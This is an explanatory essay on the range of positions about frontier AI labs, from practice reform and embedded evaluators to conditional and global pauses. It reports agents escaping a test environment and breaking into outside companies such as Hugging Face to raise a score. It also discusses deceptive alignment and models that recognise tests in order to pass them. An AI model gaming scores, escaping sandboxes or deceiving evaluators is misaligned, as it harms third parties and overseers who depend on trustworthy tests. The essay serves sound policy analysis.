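# From reforming frontier AI labs to halting frontier AI development: the range of positions

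## Background: the labs, the two poles and six questions that separate the positions

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, do research and complete long computer tasks with little supervision, and the labs intend to make them more capable. People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree widely about what to ask of these companies. Some want the labs to build more carefully, some want nobody to build frontier models at all, and many hold views that are hard to place between the two.

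The fear behind these positions is mostly about losing control of AI. Engineers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and then they test how it behaves. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and developers have to judge it largely from behaviour. But a model can behave well in tests without being aligned. In one such case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, the system acts agreeably towards the people who have power over it while it pursues something else. If the system is weak, people notice the fault and correct it, but a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, might be able to prevent the correction.

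In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) summarized the case for slowing down: safety work takes time, and if developers reach the next level of capability before they know how to make it safe, they and everyone else fail. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Events in 2026 made the worry less abstract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better models that then do the same, had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Amodei also described a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in pursuit of a better test score. The damage was small, but Amodei worried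 that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months if its abilities grew and its alignment did not. That is a forecast, whereas the incident itself shows only that agents already pursue a score by means nobody authorised.

### Why a lab hesitates to slow down alone

Several people who run labs share much of this worry and keep building. The reason they give most often is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which go on creating the danger. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies made the same point, citing "intense competitive pressure" in a July 2026 petition for an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American labs and officials also fear handing the lead to China.

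*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei's estimate that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, even a six-week delay would use up a significant part of a company's lead over its US rivals. OpenAI, which temporarily halted training of its strongest models in September 2026 to do safety work, said that the halt had done real harm to its competitive position, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

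Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Carlsmith doubts the label fits, and illustrates why with a race between two countries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because the risk is a little lower and you prefer the world that results if people survive. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

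The incentive for restraint can be strong. If extinction scores 0 and a surviving world led by your side scores 1, rushing against a rival who waits is worth 0.5. Waiting together is worth 0.9 times the value you place on a world that neither side dominates, so it is the better choice if you value that world at more than about 0.56.

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. The outcome is stable if both players rush or if both wait, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Carlsmith invented the numbers for illustration, and concedes that a player who does not believe in the risk will rush regardless. But the choice of game affects policy. In a stag hunt, credible reassurance can be enough to make a player wait, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a promise from the other side gives a player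 no reason to hold back unless something penalizes defection. A player in a stag hunt who is convinced that China (or OpenAI) will never stop has a reason to rush too, which makes the other side less likely to stop.

### The two poles

People at one pole ask labs to build more safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so the risk is not fixed. On this view, a careful company can also lead its competitors to improve, because recruits and customers reward good practice. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the prospect of authoritarian states building it first.

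People at the other pole demand that nobody build frontier AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk.

Neither position is absolute. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, and MIRI's Halt could in principle end.

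### The demand to stop: from an open letter to five kinds of pause

For years, most people who worried about AI dismissed slowing it down as unrealistic. Katja Grace criticized this in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that the same people who worked very hard on the enormous difficulties of technical alignment rejected slowing down at the first sign of difficulty.

The subject became public a few months later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565,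 including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and MIRI's then director, Nate Soares. About seven months after the letter, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted that its main request had not been met, though President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety.

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant. Scott Alexander sorted their views into five kinds in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

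No one defended the letter's own proposal, a *simple pause* of fixed length. Labs probably needed six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended, an effect known as compute overhang. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply and therefore fall behind.

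A *surgical pause* is timed to help alignment research. The leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones. They would stop for slightly less time than their rivals need to catch up. A single leading lab could do this without anyone's permission, but it would have to know how close the danger was and how large its lead was, and it might not know either.

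David Manheim argued for a *regulatory pause*, lasting until governments had set up an agency to approve new frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Such an agency is of little use if a model can deceive the inspectors or do harm during testing. People who expect models to be capable of this tend to want a *total stop*. Rob Bensinger defended one, and Alexander thought it might gain a few decades at most, because training methods and computers would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware.

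Nora Belrose opposed a pause, predicting that some labs would operate illegally, the least cautious researchers would leave for countries outside the agreement, and safety researchers would lack the models they needed to study.

Amodei later changed his mind, for reasons close to the logic of a surgical pause. In his 2026 essay, he dismisses the 2023 idea because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment on the models of that period, he argues, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. By 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing, in *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They were also saying, as Yicai reported, that they would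 rather never build it than give up human control.

### Why a single line misleads

Arranging all these views on one line from reform to a halt treats "how much stopping" as a single quantity, which makes it easy to mistake what someone is proposing. After the 2023 debate, Manheim was struck by how often opponents of a pause had attacked something its supporters did not propose.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks fail and China's leadership seems set on racing, Lifland would have development resume, as slowly as possible without losing. This plan doesn't fit at any one point on the line between the two poles, because it starts with a more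 drastic step than any Amodei proposes but could end with American labs racing to build superintelligence. A company that quits by itself doesn't fit on the line either, because it would be doing about as much as a company can be asked to do, while governments would have to do almost nothing.

Public positions can also mislead, because people may make a modest request either because they think it is enough or because they don't expect to get more. Connor Leahy, who signed the letter as head of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe complained that too many people they spoke to wanted AI progress to stop, thought this infeasible, and publicly argued only for what seemed achievable.

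In October 2025, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a rival scheme with only two positions. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people into Camp A, who say superintelligence is inevitable and their own side should build it first and safely, and Camp B, who say nobody should race to build it. There was some evidence for the split. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Tegmark offered every chief executive of a US frontier lab the chance to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none did. However, signatures are an imperfect measure of belief. Tegmark partly acknowledged this, reporting that someone at a top company had said they would sign if it weren't for the effect on their career.

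In the replies, one commenter welcomed the end of an alliance between people who wanted opposite things. Another, who fitted neither camp, supported an all-out attempt at global coordination and safety work in case it failed, but opposed a unilateral stop by a relatively responsible developer. The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* treated the camps as two compatible projects, one to stop the race by international agreement and one to make the transition go well if the race continues. Its writer, a pessimist about alignment, feared that asking people to choose a side would push sincere safety researchers towards those who simply wanted to win.

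Tegmark also expected Camp A to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B to favour binding law. The link between camp and policy has weakened. Amodei, who still rejects a halt, now asks for legislation that would make testing mandatory and limit the speed of AI-driven AI research.

### Six questions

Six questions do the sorting better than a line or a pair of camps:

1. What stops: training, deployment, research, or the use of AI to build AI?
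2. What triggers it?
3. Who else must stop?
4. Who enforces it?
5. What ends it?
6. What should a lab and its staff do in the meantime?

A halt that covers too few activities can backfire. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from the 2023 debate, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves developers free to improve their algorithms, refine finished models and buy more chips. Once the ban lapsed or somebody evaded it, developers could draw on all of those gains, and progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban. The use of AI to build AI needs its own entry in the list of activities to stop, now that Amodei and others regard it as the main source of acceleration.

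The trigger may be a date, as in the 2023 letter; a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability that sets off required safeguards or a pause; or an accident. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Carlsmith addresses who else must stop by separating individual restraint from collective restraint. An individual lab can burn its lead (called *spending the lead* below) by getting ahead, then pausing near the danger point to do safety work until its rivals catch up. Or it can drop out, stopping even though it will fall behind. It can do either without anyone else's agreement. But a lead of a few months allows a pause of only a few months, and dropping out doesn't stop the other labs, though a lab that does so can still do safety research and publish the results for them to use.

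Collective restraint needs someone to enforce it, and Carlsmith is far more hopeful about enforcement within one country than across the world. A national regulator can require a company to argue in detail that a new model is safe, and forbid it to proceed until neutral experts accept the argument. Aviation and nuclear power are already regulated roughly this way. No body has comparable authority over the United States and China, which is why proposals for a worldwide halt include draft treaties and inspections.

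### Red lights, green lights and the research in between

The questions of how a halt ends and what happens during it get the least attention in public argument, and Carlsmith's essay is most useful on these. It is about *capability restraint*, the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith distinguishes three tasks: "red-lighting" (halting further progress), "safety progress" (continuing alignment research during the halt) and "green-lighting" (approving further steps once they are safe enough).

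Some advocates would do only the first and settle the rest later. They argue that if alignment research on present-day systems is hopeless, or likely to produce capability breakthroughs by accident, then a halt that permits it has a loophole from the start. Carlsmith answers that a worldwide halt probably will not last for decades, so people should use it well while it lasts.

A halt is hard to enforce on algorithms because better training methods can come from a small team, which is much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would close the gap in a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. A halt might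 slow algorithmic progress by limiting the experiments researchers can run. AI that does AI research would speed it up, and Amodei reports that this is already happening, so the 2024 estimate may make a long halt look more feasible than it is. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could keep a halt effective for at least a few years.

Green-lighting also risks leaking the methods behind a model. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve its next model. The reviewers may need to see how the model works to judge the safety case. If some of them are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the US government will assume that the methods leak at once, perhaps to the kind of hidden project just described. Sharing everything openly would solve this, but the leading country would give up its lead. Carlsmith knows of no clean solution. A halt with no procedure for restarting avoids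 the problem until someone needs to restart.

The positions also differ on how long to wait. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warned that a brief pause might become a permanent ban, as other temporary bans on technology had. Carlsmith weighs the harm of another year of delay against the risk it removes. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at around 0.1% a year. Even on the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would abolish both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The threshold lies between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and how much to future generations. Carlsmith thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

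It follows that a halt should not last until there is something like a mathematical proof of safety, because at some point the harm from another year's delay exceeds the benefit. When that happens depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Amodei thinks a year or two could achieve a lot. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and that the United States therefore needs a deal with China. Much of their dispute about pausing comes from this difference in forecasts.

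### The 2023 letter, question by question

The six questions show how much the Future of Life Institute's letter settled and how much it left open.

| Question | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| What stops? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4; other AI research continues |
| What triggers it? | Nothing further: the pause should start immediately |
| Who else must stop? | All labs, with "all key actors" included |
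| Who enforces it? | The labs, publicly and verifiably; governments, by moratorium, if the labs do not act quickly |
| What ends it? | No stated test; the pause lasts at least six months |
| What happens meanwhile? | Labs and outside experts write shared safety protocols, and developers help governments build regulators, audits and tracking of computing power |

The intent of the entry on what stops is clear, but the entry is hard to apply because nobody can measure how powerful a system will be before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. That would have made the rule checkable, but it would have missed improvements that need little extra computation. On enforcement, the institute asked for a verifiable pause but did not describe how anyone would verify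 it.

The letter's terms for ending the pause are weaker still. It sets a six-month minimum and requires new protocols that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but it does not say whether training may resume if the six months run out before anybody meets that standard. The organisers conceded in the FAQ that the work they had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Yet they answered the objection that other countries would overtake the paused labs by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. To defend a pause long enough for the safety work, they would have needed a different answer about China.

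## Reforming how labs work

Practice reform means asking labs to develop AI more safely without asking them to stop. Each demand sets a condition on how a company trains, tests, secures or uses its models, and a company that meets it may continue. Because these demands don't settle whether anyone should build frontier AI at all, supporters of a worldwide halt can back them as a stopgap, while lab executives back them as most of what safety requires.

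Reformers ask for more than they used to. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained that Anthropic at first asked lawmakers only for transparency because nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. Amodei now wants binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable.

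### From risk reports to embedded evaluators

Reformers' basic demand is that a company write a risk assessment before it trains a model or lets its own staff use one widely. The assessment sets out what harm the model could do, how likely that is and which safeguards apply. Anthropic publishes these assessments as Risk Reports, and its February 2026 report shows why reformers want outsiders to check them. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

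Outside testing used to mean giving an organisation like METR a finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, gave three reasons why this is not enough. First, a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place the model runs, and a tester who sees only the model cannot judge those procedures. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo added that tests of the finished model could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

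Reformers therefore want embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier lab admit them. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets a few outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

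The terms of outside access matter a great deal. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms improve on those that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that METR review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing.

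OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

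The remaining demands are familiar from other industries. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities promptly when something goes badly wrong. Whistleblower protection bars it from silencing or punishing employees who reveal a serious danger. Security standards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

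Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants safety laws to leave existing liability intact, so that a company could not defend itself in court merely by showing it had complied with those laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed, but thought liability alone was not enough.

### What three states require

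California, New York and Illinois have made parts of this list compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Skadden (2026), explains that all three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York covers only models whose computation also cost more than $100 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to developers with users in these states, even if they are based elsewhere, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

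The main differences, as another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the trade news outlet The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), describe them, are in timing and audits:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
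| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The core duty is to publish a safety framework, which says how the developer will judge catastrophic risk and what it will do about it. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer decides how much risk the framework tolerates, and the penalties Morrison Foerster describes do not include holding back a dangerous model. The fines are also small, since $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

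Illinois regulates more of what happens before release. Large developers will have to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also run an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns, and give each employee who reports one monthly updates.

Illinois's definition of a critical incident leaves a large gap. An incident counts if someone is killed or injured because of a loss of control, or because a model's weights were stolen or tampered with. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only incidents that count without causing harm are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in did too little harm to count, so OpenAI would have had to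 report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in that way.

The computation threshold will also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth of that in two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that the law would not cover.

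### The race to the top

A company can also adopt these practices without any law, and Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence depends on other companies following. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and Amodei's November essay sets it out most fully. It has three main premises:

1. The size of the risk depends on how developers build AI.
2. Good practice spreads to other companies through hiring, customers and the press.
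3. It spreads faster from a company in the lead.

If these hold, a careful company near the frontier can reduce the danger from models it did not build. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since whether a criminal can use a model to plan a cyberattack plainly depends on the developer's safeguards. But the argument requires a stronger premise, that developers can now take enough care to make the risk acceptable. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz conceded that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but wrote that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the race to the top could succeed completely and still leave every lab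 at an inadequate standard. The disagreement is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so the good behaviour of current models can't settle it.

For the second premise, Amodei describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that these companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

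Embedded evaluators are a more recent test, with mixed results. Anthropic committed to them in September, Altman promised the same, and within about two months OpenAI had signed up four outside organisations. But OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise. Government pressure may therefore explain the agreements as much as imitation does. OpenAI's version was also weaker than Anthropic's. A race driven by reputation will probably spread the visible part of a practice best, because recruits and journalists can easily see whether a company has evaluators but will find it much harder to tell full access from access to one training run.

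Amodei admits that the third premise has a drawback. A leading company pulls others upward more strongly, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz used this against the strategy, arguing that if a company can set a good example from second place, or from joint first, it doesn't have to push the frontier forward to do so.

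Whether leading is worth it depends on how much Anthropic's example lowers the industry's total risk and how much the extra speed raises it. If the example cuts risk by a fifth, the extra speed must raise it by less than a quarter for the strategy to reduce risk overall, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are evidence of good faith, but they do not show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

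Outsiders do know that Anthropic itself has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The argument depends on how much Anthropic's speed makes its rivals hurry, which the estimate does not measure.

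### Who sets the terms

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei is sincere but objected to letting the AI industry shape its own regulation. He noted that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, and expected the company to revise them if they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with the threat of enormous fines.

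Pay is another problem. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as lab staff will eventually apply for jobs at the labs, but matching lab salaries would require money from the industry's backers. Karpf drew a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

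In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made the case against METR in particular. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses payment from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

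METR's published work answers part of this criticism. METR faulted the February Risk Report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An evaluator mainly trying to please its host would probably have kept quiet about the threshold. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to overrule the company.

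Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the record less well. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and by the end of November he was warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Karpf's objection still holds on the question of who writes the rules, since Anthropic helped to pass all three state laws and already does much of what it wants the government to require.

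Illinois addresses part of the Enron problem by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and banning payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still hires the auditor, as Enron did. A federal agency could remove that dependence, but Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled, with some chance of progress once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

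### Groundwork for a later pause

Reformers can also argue that anyone who wants a pause will need what reform provides. A promise to slow down is worth little if no outsider can see what a lab is training, which is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying such promises. Incident reports and risk assessments would give lawmakers the evidence to aim stricter rules at real dangers. This argument does not depend on trusting Amodei's motives, and it gives supporters of a halt a reason to want reform even if they think it is far too little.

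METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is a fair test of the idea. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, and the public learned something important that only insiders could have known. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

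That may be enough for a government that trusts METR, but it would not reassure a Chinese lab deciding whether to hold back, or an American lab that suspects METR is too close to Anthropic. The terms announced in October are stricter about what Anthropic may remove, but they still let it withhold details of model architecture.

Timing is a further weakness in the plan to gather evidence before acting. In June 2026 Amodei thought another year or two of progress at the existing rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so lawmakers could receive the first reports, which were meant to help them prepare for such systems, at about the time the systems arrive.

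### A lab that meets every demand

Suppose a lab does everything on the reformers' list. It publishes honest risk assessments, gives its evaluators full access, reports incidents within 72 hours, protects whistleblowers and keeps its weights secure. Its researchers and evaluators then agree that nobody knows how to align the model it plans to train next. Under the Illinois law, the lab would have to assess the danger and apply whatever safeguards its own framework prescribes. If the framework does not require it to stop, the lab can start training even if the evaluators publish a warning.

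Amodei's June proposal would do somewhat better, since the government could block the model's release. But as Apollo pointed out, a misaligned model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. The comparison with aviation also fails here. An inspector who finds a cracked wing can ground the aircraft until the manufacturer makes a repair that engineers already understand, but if researchers do not know how to align a model, the regulator has no repair to require. The lab may not even know that its model is misaligned, because a model that recognises its tests could pass all of them, and even honest and thorough reports on it would then be wrong.

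A reformer can answer that careful work will keep alignment ahead of capability, so the case won't arise. Amodei is counting on this, and if he is wrong, Anthropic's promise to stop depends on Anthropic noticing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions about development. To give them weight, someone has to decide in advance which findings would require a lab to stop and who would enforce this. Such a rule goes beyond reforming how labs work, because it would prohibit them from building under some conditions.

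## Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

A threshold pause is a commitment to stop training or deploying a model if it reaches a stated level of dangerous ability before the safeguards for that level are ready. The company decides in advance which findings would make it stop, so that it doesn't first face the decision when it has a valuable model and rivals are a few months behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks built around such thresholds, but they differ in whether they promise to stop.

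### From a named ability to a stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". For example, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human involvement.

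OpenAI then tests the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including questions on how to fix failed laboratory procedures. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI treats the score as a minimum, because someone with better software around the model might get better results from it. If the results leave doubt, specialists can run slower studies, some in a laboratory. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

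A model rated High needs safeguards before release. OpenAI might show that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, or that only trusted users have access. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft. If the safeguards against misuse are missing, OpenAI holds back the release but can keep developing the model. At Critical, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

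Holding back a release is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development. It delays revenue, but the company can keep improving its model, whereas a company that halts development can lose its lead. However, holding back a release does not address Apollo's concern about harm that occurs before release.

### The case for waiting

In the September 2023 debate about pausing AI, supporters of a *conditional pause* wanted regulators to impose a rule of this kind on every developer. In one version, the trigger was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. A developer would stop when its model could complete, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could resume after showing that the dangers would not arise. The alternative was an unconditional pause, such as a ban on any system more powerful than GPT-4.

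Waiting for dangerous capabilities before pausing would give safety researchers stronger models to study, as a surgical pause would. Evidence of danger would probably have grown by then, and with it the public's willingness to tolerate a long pause. The rule would also be easier to pass, because few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Supporters of a conditional pause conceded that an unconditional one was easier to explain and harder to game, but they didn't expect the leading companies to game a conditional one in the short term.

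A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities can work only if waiting for evidence of those capabilities before stopping has the fewest downsides, the evidence arrives in time, and developers stop when it does.

The supporters were right that a threshold rule costs society as a whole less than a ban at the level of GPT-4. The ban would have blocked every later model, including all those that turned out to be manageable, while a threshold rule blocks only models that test as dangerous. But the company that has to stop loses more by stopping later, because the trigger comes when its model is more valuable than any it has built before and rivals have the most to gain by overtaking it. The costs OpenAI reported from its September halt are an example.

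An objection at the time was that governments are slow. A law can take months or years to come into force after it passes, and a treaty far longer, so a government that waits for alarming test results before it acts will be too late. That is a good reason to pass the rule early, but the rule can still include a condition, since legislators could set the trigger years before any model reaches it. The delay is a more serious problem for a pause that needs foreign governments to agree.

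### Whether the warning comes in time

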